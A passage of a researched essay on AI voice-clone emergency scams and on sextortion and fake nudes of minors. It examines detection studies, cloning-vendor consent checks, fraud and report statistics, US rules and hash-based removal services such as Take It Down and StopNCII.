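A removal request or a lawsuit has to identify the fake, for example with a web address or a copy of the file. A phone call usually leaves neither. Suppose a scammer finds the chemistry teacher's recorded lessons on YouTube, decides to rob her father, and uploads part of a lesson to a voice-cloning service. A few seconds of her speech can be enough. One neural network, the encoder, reduces her voice to a numerical description. A second, the decoder, uses that description to read aloud whatever the scammer types in her voice, or to make a recording of someone else sound like her, as *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains.

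A father answers a call from an unknown number and hears what sounds like his daughter, crying that she has caused a car accident. The cloned voice may speak for ten seconds of a ten-minute call before a man takes over, claiming to be her lawyer. He says that bail is due within the hour, that a courier will collect the cash, and that telling anyone would make things worse for her.

YouTube and Meta can check videos and advertisements because these are uploaded to their platforms. A phone call that uses a cloned voice isn't uploaded, so neither hash matching nor YouTube's planned voice matching can check it. A 48-hour removal deadline wouldn't help even if one applied, because there would be no upload to remove.

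### When anyone can tell that a voice was cloned

In January 2023, Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call from an unknown number and heard a sobbing voice she believed was her 15-year-old daughter Briana's. A man then demanded a million dollars, before lowering the demand to $50,000 in cash. DeStefano was at a dance studio, where other mothers called the police and her husband. Within minutes they confirmed that Briana was safe with her father. That June, DeStefano told a US Senate subcommittee about the call. She said Briana had no public social media accounts but had given a few interviews about sports and school.

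DeStefano was certain she had heard Briana's voice, but a terrified parent might mistake a stranger's sobs for her child's. There is no public recording of the call and no known arrest, so nobody has been able to check whether software produced the voice.

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) recount the case in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call, and a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, a service that offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Kramer was fined $6 million, and the telecommunications company that transmitted the calls was fined $1 million. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted Kramer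 of the criminal charges.

Biden's fame helped investigators. The same 40-second message reached thousands of phones, and reporters could ask the White House whether he had recorded it. The people who made it were also in the United States. A family call typically has one witness, who was frightened during the call.

The scam also works without AI. In March 2025, federal prosecutors in Vermont charged 25 Canadians over a scheme that allegedly took more than $21 million from older Americans in over 40 states. According to the charges, callers around Montreal posed as grandchildren who had been arrested after a crash, and accomplices posed as their lawyers. The case did not depend on voice cloning. A caller can fool a grandparent by crying over a bad line and letting the grandparent supply the name ("Is that you, Daniel?").

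### Fraud figures by age

In 2024, people over 60 filed 147,127 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and reported losing nearly $5 billion. They accounted for about 17% of all complaints but 29% of the $16.6 billion in total losses. Separate reports to the FTC that year also showed larger losses among older people. The median loss was $417 for people in their twenties, $1,000 for those in their seventies and $1,650 for those aged 80 or over. But among people who reported a fraud, 44% of those in their twenties had lost money, compared with 24% of those in their seventies.

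These totals cover every kind of fraud, from fake investments to shopping scams, without separating out cloned voices. The percentages also don't show that young people are easier to fool, since older people may be more willing to report a failed attempt. Many victims never report anything. When the FTC tried to correct for this, its estimate of what older Americans lost to fraud in 2023 ranged from $7.1 billion to $61.5 billion, depending on the assumptions.

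A complaint form can include a question about whether the caller used AI, but the person filling it in rarely knows. If the teacher's father writes "it was her voice exactly", he could have heard a clone or a good mimic, or he could have panicked and mistaken another voice for hers. A count based on such answers would miss people who heard a clone but never suspected AI.

Surveys have the same problem, because the calls that respondents report can't be checked. In a 2023 McAfee survey of about 7,000 people in seven countries, 10% said an AI voice scam had targeted them personally. In a 2024 survey for Starling Bank, 28% of UK adults said this had happened to them in the past year. The rate could have risen that much, but respondents may also have counted different things, such as any robotic-sounding call. McAfee sells protection against scams, and Starling was promoting family code words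 at the time, so both had a reason to publicize a high number.

### What listeners can hear

Experiments avoid this uncertainty because the researchers know which voices they made. Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 native English speakers in the United States, each from two recordings. In the first of two tests, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices might be artificial.

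| Pair of clips | How often the median listener answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The last row shows that listeners weren't simply saying "same" to everything. In the second test, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, when guessing would give 50%. Earlier studies found accuracies of 70% to 80%, but they used less advanced cloning tools.

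The first test is closer to what the teacher's father faces, because he is wondering whether the caller is his daughter and may not think of AI. He has the advantage of having known her voice all her life, while the listeners in the test heard strangers in clips that averaged about five seconds. But the listeners were calm and had nothing to do except listen. An experiment that played relatives' voices over a phone line to people under stress would be much more informative than another test with strangers.

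Listener age made no significant difference in either test. That is mildly reassuring about older people, but the average listener was 35 and the oldest was 77, so the result is weak evidence about people in their eighties. The speaker's gender did matter in the first test, where listeners answered "same person" more often for men's voices than for women's, with real and cloned pairs combined. Barrington and colleagues suggest that cloning tools may have been trained on too few women's voices and so copy them less faithfully. If so, women were slightly better protected by accident, and better training data would remove that advantage.

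Listeners in a later study were even less able to tell cloned voices from real ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 voices from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty UK listeners judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from both the cloned and real recordings, so listeners had fewer clues than a phone call might offer.

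Lavan and colleagues also mixed the same real recordings with generic AI voices, which are easier to spot than clones. Listeners then called 81% of the real recordings human, compared with 62% when they were mixed with clones. Good clones may therefore make people doubt real voices too. If the teacher really does call from a hospital on a borrowed phone, a father who has read about cloning might hang up on her.

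A third experiment, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), asked 22 people whether the voices in 16 scam clips were human or AI. The scripts covered bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Two human speakers read half the clips and two stock AI voices read the other half, with the same scripted "uhs" and "ums". Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, well below chance. They treated hesitation and emotion as signs of a human, though the AI voices had them too.

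I would not put much weight on that 37.5%. The experiment used only two human speakers, so one stilted reader could account for much of it. The paper also reports that listeners could barely tell the voices apart, but accuracy so far below half would normally mean that they noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion. And the AI voices were not clones of anyone, so the experiment can't show how people react to a familiar voice.

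A little practice may not help people recognize a cloned voice. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make their answers more accurate. The researchers hope longer, more targeted training could make use of that neural difference.

### Consent checks in cloning products

A voice-cloning company could stop the scammer before he makes the call by checking that the speaker has agreed to have her voice cloned. This would protect the teacher even if she hadn't enrolled anywhere and didn't know the product existed.

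Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, examined six voice-cloning products in March 2025. Its staff could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio with four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo). These four companies asked users to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice, typically by ticking a box, but had no technical means of checking. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning harder. Descript, for example, had the speaker record a consent statement, which a scammer can't simply copy from a public recording.

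Such a check isn't foolproof, since someone could try to assemble the statement from other recordings or make it with a different cloning tool. It also doesn't cover software that people run on their own computers. But it treats everyone alike. In 2024, ElevenLabs took a different approach for some voices, introducing "no-go voices" to block clones of candidates for US president and UK prime minister. This was a sensible response to the Biden robocall, but it favors famous people. The company needs to know whose voice to block, and it hasn't been given the teacher's.

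### Whom each defense serves

Banks were early users of voice enrollment. A customer records a sample, the bank stores a template, and on later calls the system checks whether the caller matches the template. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) noted reports that clones could fool such systems. A clone of the teacher's voice might therefore be more useful for getting into her bank account than for deceiving her father.

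A perfect voice check at a bank wouldn't stop a scammer who clones a woman's voice to ask her father for emergency money. If the father phones the bank to arrange the payment, the system will correctly recognize him. An employee who asks why a 74-year-old suddenly needs $9,000 in cash has a better chance of stopping the scam, unless the scammer has coached the father on what to answer.

Some phones now warn their owners of suspected scams during a call. Google introduced Scam Detection in late 2024 for English-language calls in the United States on Pixel 6 and later models. During 2025 it extended the feature to newer Pixels in several other countries, including the UK and India. The phone checks the conversation for patterns typical of scams, such as pressure to pay with gift cards, and sounds an alert. It does this on the device, which limits the loss of privacy. The feature was off by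 default at launch, and Google said it would not run on calls with saved contacts. It doesn't help pensioners with old phones or landlines, or people whose families speak an unsupported language.

In 2025, the South Korean carrier LG Uplus gave its ixi-O calling app a detector that examines the voice itself for signs of synthesis. Such detectors may work less well for some accents and languages, for the same reasons as the video detectors described earlier.

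Phone companies can also verify the number a call comes from. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's company attaches a digital signature to the call, and the receiving company checks it. This makes it harder for a scammer to display the teacher's number on her father's phone. But the signature doesn't verify who is talking, and a scammer who calls from an unfamiliar number and says the teacher's phone was confiscated doesn't need to fake her number.

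| Defense | Who benefits | What someone must do beforehand | How the emergency call can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent check in a cloning product | Anyone whose voice a user uploads | Nothing | The scammer uses another tool |
| Voice check at a bank | The account holder | Enroll a voice | The father asks for the payment himself |
| Scam warning on a phone | Owners of supported phones | Often, switch it on | His phone, country or language isn't covered |
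| Verified caller number | People on participating networks | Nothing | The scammer uses an unfamiliar number |
| Calling the relative back | Anyone | Have the real number | She doesn't answer |
| Family code word | Families who have agreed on one | Choose it and remember it | He is too frightened to ask |

A family code word is one of the few defenses that does not get weaker as voice clones improve, because cloning a person's voice does not reveal the word. But a caller may avoid giving the word by claiming to be too badly hurt to talk, and a family that uses its dog's name has probably posted that name online.

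Calling back largely resolved the DeStefano case, but others had to do it because DeStefano was on the phone with the scammer throughout. Scammers insist on secrecy to prevent such checks. An older person who lives alone has no one in the room to make the second call, and this probably matters more than how well he can hear.

### Enrolling relatives' voices

A phone could in principle check callers' voices the way YouTube checks faces. The teacher would record a sample, her father's phone would store a template of her voice, and when a caller claimed to be her, the phone would compare the caller's voice with the template. No major phone maker or carrier appears to offer this. Setup would require her consent and a few minutes of her time, which most families could manage.

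A voice template would be good at catching a stranger who pretends to be the teacher, but it might still fail against a clone, which is made to match her voice. Human listeners accepted most clones in the first test by Barrington and colleagues. Software can do better in some conditions. POI-Forensics, a detector that compares a suspect video with genuine ones, had an average AUC of 85% when it used only the voice, but it used clear recordings from several occasions. A phone line carries less of the sound, and the teacher sobbing after a real accident would not sound much like she does in her lessons, so the phone might reject her genuine call and accept the clone.

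### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. These are assumed numbers, and they are generous for a noisy phone line. How far her father should trust an alarm depends on how common clones are among the calls that the phone checks:

share of alarms that are correct = (c × d) / (c × d + (1 − c) × f)

where *c* is the share of calls with a cloned voice, *d* is the share of clones that the detector catches and *f* is the share of genuine calls that it wrongly flags. For a million calls, this gives:

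| Share of calls with a clone | Clones caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | About 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | About 49% |
| 1 in 20 | 47,500 | 9,500 | About 83% |

The detector is equally good in every row. At one clone in 10,000 calls, a man who gets five calls a day would see a false alarm about every three weeks and a real clone about once in five and a half years. He would have learned to ignore the warnings long before the first correct one. With clones this rare, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 genuine calls to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be correct. Barrington and colleagues likewise warn that call detectors would need exceedingly high accuracy, and that a poor one could give people a false sense of security.

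### Context tells more than the voice

Checking fewer calls moves the results from the top row to the bottom one. Suppose the phone first looks for an unfamiliar number, a relative in trouble, an urgent demand for money and a request for secrecy, and the detector checks only the calls that fit. Of the million calls, 1,800 fit, and 90 of those are clones, or one in 20. The detector catches about 86 of them and raises only 17 false alarms. That is about nine fewer clones caught than if it checked every call, but nearly 10,000 fewer false alarms.

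But most of the benefit now comes from matching calls to the pattern, before the phone analyzes the voice. If 1,000 of the 1,710 other calls that fit the pattern are scams by people who imitate a grandchild without AI, as in the Vermont case, the voice detector would pass about 990 of them as genuine human speech. That result would be correct but badly misleading to someone deciding whether to hand over cash. A warning on all 1,800 calls would be right about 1,090 of them, or 61%, and would cover both kinds of scam.

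A caller can also use a cloned voice honestly. Lavan and colleagues mention that people who have lost the ability to speak can use a clone of their own former voice. A detector would flag every call such a person made to her family, correctly identifying the voice as cloned even though she was not impersonating anyone.

This is also why I doubt the advice from Barrington and colleagues to keep a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. In their second test, longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two, though the effect of scripting was not statistically significant. The questions might expose a clone that can play only a prepared clip, but the "lawyer" may already have taken over, and an automated system can now hold a conversation.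 Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people complied with scam calls despite voicing suspicion, so more time on the phone may help the scammer more than the listener. The listener can settle the matter without judging a voice by hanging up and calling the teacher.

### A federal rule that leaves out relatives

In the United States, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, in effect since April 1, 2024, prohibits posing as a government body, a business, or one of their officials or agents. It doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be someone's daughter. The rule lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties in court.

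A scammer who clones the teacher's voice still commits fraud under other laws. If his accomplice poses as a police officer instead of a lawyer, the accomplice also breaks the impersonation rule. The rule could therefore apply to many family emergency calls, but only because of who the second speaker pretends to be.

When its commissioners approved the rule by 3 votes to 0, the FTC also proposed prohibiting the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would have extended liability to companies that supply goods or services when they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use them for illegal impersonation. According to law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI*, this could cover an AI platform that knowingly lets a scammer impersonate people, or a payment company that knowingly handles the proceeds.

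The supplier provision could have done more for private families than the ban itself, because a cloning company with an address and a bank account is easier to pursue than a caller who is often abroad and anonymous. Its effect would have depended on the meaning of "reason to know", which ArentFox Schiff considered hard to predict. A company that lets users clone any voice after ticking a box might have reason to know that some of them are scammers, or it might successfully argue that it knew nothing about the particular scammer in a case.

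Public comments on the proposal closed on April 30, 2024, and the FTC held an informal hearing on January 17, 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline from the consumer group Truth in Advertising. The agency appears not to have adopted it since. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda*, published in August 2026, lists the impersonation rule among its current rulemakings but doesn't give the status of the part about individuals.

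On September 24, 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a different change, aimed at the role of online platforms. In its notice, the agency blames search engines, social media and other marketplaces "that profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether or not those parties are legitimate, as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) reported that the announcement gave no specific wording for a new rule, and the agency may take other action instead.

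The FTC set a November 30, 2026 deadline for comments, according to PRIA's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*, a page from a service that tracks regulations. A rule on advertising could help people who see ads for a fake bank or government agency in their feeds. It would do little for the teacher's father, because a scammer can phone him without buying an ad.

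## Sextortion and fake nudes of minors

In sextortion, as in the fake emergency call, someone frightens a person into acting at once and in secret. But the target is the person in the picture, often a teenager, and the threat can work before anyone posts the picture. The picture may be real, or AI may have made it from an ordinary photo.

Financial sextortion and AI fakes of schoolchildren typically differ, though news coverage often treats them as one problem. In financial sextortion, someone the victim knows only online demands money. The known victims are mostly teenage boys, who need someone to stop the threat, usually within hours. In the typical school case, such as Elliston Berry's, a pupil makes fake nudes of classmates, usually girls, and other pupils pass them around. These victims need the pictures removed and their school to act.

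### Boys, girls and demands for money

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. In 2025 the CyberTipline received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Many involved teenage boys, and NCMEC knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who took their own lives after being targeted in this way.

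British figures skew even more toward boys. Report Remove, a UK service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken down, received 394 sextortion reports in 2025, up 23% from the year before. Boys made 98% of them, according to The Independent's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* (2026).

Surveys find many girls among the victims of sextortion. For *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the autumn of 2024. It asked whether anyone had threatened, before they turned 18, to share a sexual image of them to make them do something. Among those aged 13 to 17, 21% of girls and 19% of boys said yes.

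The blackmailers' demands differed more between male and female victims. Among male victims, 36% had faced demands for money, compared with 13% of female victims, who more often faced demands for further images. But the survey had 161 female victims and 105 male victims, so these percentages represent about 21 women and girls and 38 men and boys. Roughly a third of those pressed for money were therefore female. Report Remove covers a different country and all kinds of sextortion, but its female share of 2% still looks too low. Girls may be less likely to report sextortion, or to describe what happened to them that way.

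In Thorn's 2024 survey, 36% of LGBTQ+ teenagers said someone had sextorted them, compared with 18% of other teenagers. Only 77 LGBTQ+ teenagers took part, so the true figure could easily be 26% or 46%, but both are well above 18%. Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025* (2025) reports that one in seven victims, and 28% of LGBTQ+ victims, had harmed themselves as a result.

### Do fake nudes mostly target girls?

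The known school cases suggest that fake nudes of minors mostly depict girls. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged two boys in December 2024 over AI-made nudes of about 60 girls, most of them from the boys' own school. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports a 2024 survey in which 74% of those who admitted making such fakes had depicted females and 25% had depicted males. However, only 24 people admitted it, and most had made fakes of adults.

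By contrast, more boys than girls report being victims themselves. In the 2024 survey, 7% of boys and 5% of girls aged 13 to 17 said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had used technology to create deepfake nudes of them. Among those aged 13 and 14, the figures were 10% for boys and 4% for girls. A year later, Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) put the figures at 5% of teenage boys and 2% of teenage girls.

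If the 657 teenagers in the later survey were split evenly between boys and girls, those percentages amount to about 16 boys and 7 girls, too few to show that boys are the main victims. The question also covers fakes made by anyone, so the boys who answered yes could include some whose blackmailers threatened them with a fake and some whose friends made one as a joke. In the 2024 survey, 13% of sextortion victims said the blackmailer had used AI to make a fake nude of them, with almost no difference between the sexes. Girls may also be less likely to know that a fake of them exists if boys share it only among themselves.

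The school cases and the surveys are compatible. Most fakes that spread through a school seem to show girls, but boys learn that someone has made a fake of them more often than the headlines suggest. A school that prepares only for fakes spreading among students could overlook a boy who is being blackmailed.

### Reports and prevalence

Some of the best-known figures count reports, and others estimate prevalence. A report is something a company or a person sent to a hotline, and there may be several reports about one victim, or none. Prevalence is the share of a population that has had a given experience, which only a survey can estimate.

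| Source | What it measures | Whom it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Reports of financial sextortion in 2025 | Reports from many countries | More than 50,000 |
| Report Remove | Sextortion reports in 2025 | Children in the UK | 394 |
| Thorn, 2024 survey | Ever sextorted | 724 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | 20% |
| Thorn, 2025 survey | Ever sextorted | 657 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | 6% |
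| Thorn, 2024 survey | Ever had a fake nude made of them | The same 724 | 6% |
| Thorn, 2025 survey | Ever had a fake nude made of them | The same 657 | 4% |
| UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL | Had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year | Internet users aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries | An estimated 1.2 million children |

NCMEC had received more than 36,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2024, according to NCMEC (2026), so the number rose by more than a third in a year. Some of that rise may come from the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that requires US companies to report the online enticement of children, which includes sextortion. Most sextortion reports come from companies, so better detection or more diligent reporting by a single company can raise the total without any change in the number of victims.

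The two Thorn surveys' results differ by far more than chance would explain. Of the roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, 6% would be about 1.3 million victims and 20% about 4.2 million. Both surveys asked about threats to share a nude or mostly nude image of the person, whether real or fake. Thorn suggests that the respondents' ages and the order of the questions may explain part of the gap, but age can't explain the difference between 20% and 6% because both figures cover the same ages. Thorn recruited from panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, and contacted minors through their parents, so neither sample was random. The surveys are better for comparing groups than for estimating the number of victims.

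According to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’*, the international survey used nationally representative household samples, with about 1,000 internet-using children in each country. In the worst-affected countries, 1 child in 25 said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them in the past year. That is about 40 children in a sample of 1,000, so the true rate in such a country is probably between 3% and 5%. Thorn also found a rate of 4% among American teenagers, but it asked whether this had ever happened, not whether it had happened in the past year. UNICEF interviewed a parent or caregiver in each household as well as the child, and some children may have stayed silent for fear the adult would find out.

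The largest figures on AI and child abuse are poor measures of sextortion and fake nudes of minors. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in AI training data and gave no usable information on victims or offenders. About 182,000 reports involved people who possessed AI-made abuse images, made them or tried to. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, recorded a 26,385% rise in AI-made abuse videos in 2025, according to HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge*. That was a rise from 13 videos the year before to about 3,440. Neither total shows how often pupils make fakes of each other.

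### How a fingerprint finds a copy

Suppose a 15-year-old pupil of the chemistry teacher receives a fake nude of herself from a friend who saw it in a group chat. She can ask platforms to block it without sending it to anyone. PDQ, a fingerprinting method that Meta published in 2019 and StopNCII uses for photos, works like this:

1. Software on her phone shrinks the picture to a small black-and-white version and describes its broad pattern of light and dark with 256 numbers.
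2. It replaces each number above the middle value with a 1 and each of the others with a 0. These 256 bits are the fingerprint, and nobody can turn them back into the picture.
3. Her phone sends only the fingerprint, which the service adds to a list for participating platforms.
4. Each platform computes fingerprints for the images on its own service and compares them with the list.

The comparison counts the positions at which two fingerprints differ:

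d(a, b) = number of positions where a and b have different bits

With a threshold of 31, two images match if their fingerprints differ in at most 31 of the 256 bits, or about 12%. Suppose the fingerprint of the girl's picture begins 10110010, and that of a smaller copy on Instagram begins 10110110. These first eight bits differ only in the sixth position. If five of the remaining 248 bits also differ, the total is six, so the copy matches.

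Now a classmate puts the same holiday photo into the tool again and gets a picture with a different body and background. Here are some made-up but realistic distances:

| Image on the platform | Bits that differ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the fake | 0 | Match |
| Resized copy | 6 | Match |
| New fake made from the same photo | 97 | No match |
| Unrelated picture | 128 | No match |

The girl's face is the same in both fakes, but the fingerprint describes the whole picture and doesn't identify who is in it. A second fake that changed little of the picture might still match, but she couldn't count on it. To block the new one, she would have to get a copy and submit it too.

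Ignoring faces also limits false matches and means that the girl leaves no template of her face with anyone. If each bit of a fingerprint were a coin toss, the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures would differ in 128 bits on average, and the chance of their differing in 31 or fewer would be about 1 in 10³⁷. A platform that compared 10 million new images a day with 273,000 fingerprints would make 2.7 trillion comparisons a day and still expect practically no accidental matches. Real pictures resemble each other more than coin tosses do, so mistakes happen, but adding more people to the list doesn't cause the large number of false matches that widening face matching could.

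### Three free services

Take It Down, Report Remove and StopNCII all use fingerprints, but they serve different people.

| | Take It Down | Report Remove | StopNCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | NCMEC | The IWF and Childline, a British helpline for children | The British charity SWGfL |
| Who can use it | Anyone whose image shows them under 18, even if they are now an adult | People under 18 in the UK | Adults whose image shows them at 18 or older |
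| What the user provides | The file, which stays on the device | The file or a link to it | The file, which stays on the device |
| Who first looks at the image | The platform that finds a match | An IWF analyst | The platform that finds a match |
| Who uses the fingerprints | Participants have included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, OnlyFans and Pornhub | The IWF's member companies | Participants have included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Bumble and Bing |

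None of the three requires an account on the platform where the image appears, a recording of the user's face or any public presence. Take It Down and StopNCII don't ask for the user's name either. This is some of the clearest evidence against the claim that protection favors people with a large verified media footprint.

Report Remove requires more trust than the other two services because the child has to let a stranger see the picture. In return, an analyst confirms that the picture is illegal before its fingerprint goes to companies, and the IWF can follow up on a link the child has found. With the other two services, a prankster could submit a news photo as a nude. The platform would discover this when it reviewed a match, so the false submission would waste a reviewer's time but shouldn't get the photo removed.

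Take It Down received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering more than 273,000 images and videos. Its website was available in 36 languages by the end of the year, and after the United States, most visitors came from India, Brazil, Turkey and Mexico. The submission figures don't measure how many copies platforms found, or how many of the images had been posted at all.

Removal figures are scarcer. Microsoft said in September 2024 that its Bing search engine had acted on 268,899 images using StopNCII's fingerprints. That count can include many copies of one picture, so it doesn't show how many people got help. A low number of matches can also be good news, because a picture that a blackmailer never posts produces no match.

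Platforms join these services voluntarily, and a fingerprint has no effect on a site that doesn't check the list. Companies also choose whether to use a separate list of known abuse images that NCMEC's analysts have reviewed. By the end of 2025, 78 companies were using it, although more than 2,000 had registered to send reports to the CyberTipline.

### When the child has no copy

A boy who sent a blackmailer a real photo may still have it on his phone. If so, he can submit it within minutes, and Instagram can then recognize it if the blackmailer tries to post it there.

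In Thorn's 2024 survey, 52% of sextortion victims had not knowingly shared the image used to threaten them. Twenty percent said the blackmailer had recorded them through a webcam without their consent, and 32% said the blackmailer had taken a screenshot of a disappearing message. In both cases, the blackmailer may have the only copy. Another 23% said the blackmailer had used a picture of someone else and threatened to claim it showed the victim. Victims could choose more than one answer, so these shares overlap.

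A blackmailer may send the child a fake as proof, which the child could then submit for fingerprinting, but there is nothing to submit if the blackmailer only threatens to make one. An adult facing that threat can at least enroll in YouTube's face matching to find out if a fake appears there, but no one under 18 can use the tool.

If a blackmailer sends the picture to the victim's friends through an end-to-end encrypted app, the company running the app can't see it and so can't compare its fingerprint with a list on its servers. NCMEC says offenders now move conversations to private and encrypted apps more quickly, and that some of these apps send it few reports or none. But encryption also protects the privacy of children who ask a friend or doctor for help, so removing it would harm some people too. Software on the phone can help without breaking encryption. Instagram, for example, blurs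 suspected nude images in teenagers' messages by default, which spares the recipient but leaves the blackmailer with the picture.

Platforms also have little time. Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) reported that NCMEC noticed in late 2023 that blackmail of children was getting much faster. Previously, contact between an offender and a child had lasted days or even years. A 48-hour removal deadline is too long for a boy who has been told to pay by midnight, and it doesn't start until someone has posted the picture and he has reported it.

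### Where minors have more protection than adults

The woman in the Instagram case lost months because Meta had no signal that she objected to the video. A minor doesn't need to signal an objection, because US federal law treats a sexually explicit image of a minor, including an AI-made fake of a real child, as child sexual abuse material whether or not the child agreed to it. A boy who willingly sent such a photo to his girlfriend can still have it removed without proving that he later changed his mind.

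The law also gives minors an organization that acts for them. US companies must tell NCMEC about such material when they become aware of it. NCMEC can then notify the site that hosts the image, and keeps sending notices until the site deals with it. It sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and images and videos took an average of 2.6 days to come down. The median page named in a copyright notice about intimate images took more than 45 days. One figure is a mean and the other a median, and NCMEC's average may leave out images that never came down, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, a private child with NCMEC's help seems to get images removed much faster than an adult who sends notices alone.

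NCMEC also sends notices about some pictures that may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, such as suggestive images of a child it has already identified as a victim. The TAKE IT DOWN Act often would not cover a similar picture of an adult.

A reviewer still has to know that the person is a minor. AI can give a 16-year-old an adult's body, so a moderator may think the fake shows a grown woman. A Take It Down submission solves this because using the service amounts to saying that the image shows someone under 18, which an ordinary report under "nudity" may not make clear.

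The same law makes it harder to help victims. A parent who forwards the picture to a lawyer, or a teacher who saves it as evidence, could be handling illegal material. Some teenagers who took the original picture themselves fear getting into trouble, which gives a blackmailer another way to threaten them.

### Shame, and telling an adult

All of these services depend on a frightened child asking for help. Thorn's 2024 survey compared what young people thought they would do about a fake nude with what 82 victims had done.

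| Response | People without the experience who said they would | Victims who did |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a parent or trusted relative | 62% | 34% |
| Report it to the platform | 57% | 35% |
| Report it to the police | 53% | 21% |
| Report it to the school | 42% | 23% |
| Block the person | 56% | 48% |

Eighty-two victims are too few for precise figures, but the gaps for parents and police are too wide to be due to sampling chance. Victims mostly chose blocking, the response that requires the least explaining. Blocking stops the messages but doesn't prompt the platform to look for the picture.

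The youngest children may be getting harder to reach. In its 2025 survey, Thorn found that one in five minors who had experienced an online sexual interaction, such as a request for a nude photo, had told nobody. Since 2020, children aged 9 to 12 have become less likely to ask for help in person, while teenagers have become more likely to. Fifteen percent of minors who had such an interaction asked an AI tool for advice, so a chatbot that suggests using Take It Down and talking to a trusted adult could reach some children who wouldn't call a helpline.

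Of the public sextortion reports whose source NCMEC knows, 94% come from the victim or a parent, and most of those come from the children themselves. NCMEC advises victims to get help before deciding whether to pay, because paying or cooperating rarely stops the blackmail. It offers free help by phone and email.

Police have limited capacity to follow up. The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation's four agents assigned to these crimes were trying to identify and locate more than 150 child victims of sextortion, or nearly 40 per agent (TBI, 2026). Nationally, Coffren (2025) told a US Senate committee on NCMEC's behalf that its systems flagged an average of more than 1,400 reports a day in 2024 as possibly involving a child in imminent danger. A teenager who faces a credible threat but no physical danger may have to wait behind those cases.

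### What schools do

A school can respond to a fake nude in ways a platform can't. Its staff know the girl in the picture, so they don't need her passport to confirm she is real. They can find out who made the image, keep him away from her and tell the other parents. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 34% of the teenage victims had told their school and 30% had gone to the police.

The school in Lancaster received a tip about AI nudes through a state reporting system in November 2023 but did not tell the police, who began investigating only in mid-2024. By then the boys had made hundreds of images and videos. The head of the school and its board president left after parents protested. Calling the police in the first week would have helped the girls more than any platform rule or verified media footprint.

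The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that a 13-year-old girl in Louisiana had asked for help with AI-generated nudes of her and her friends. The pictures were circulating on Snapchat, where messages disappear. The adults couldn't find them, and the principal doubted that they existed. Later that day the girl hit a boy on the school bus who she said was showing one of the pictures around, and the school district expelled her. The authorities later charged two boys.

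The Louisiana case shows the limits of waiting for a copy of the picture. A school needs enough evidence to avoid punishing an innocent pupil, but without seeing the picture it can still separate the children, call the police and listen when several girls tell the same story. Under British guidance, school staff should not copy, save or share such images and generally should not view them, so requiring the picture before anyone acts would also put teachers in a difficult position.

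### Paying for relief

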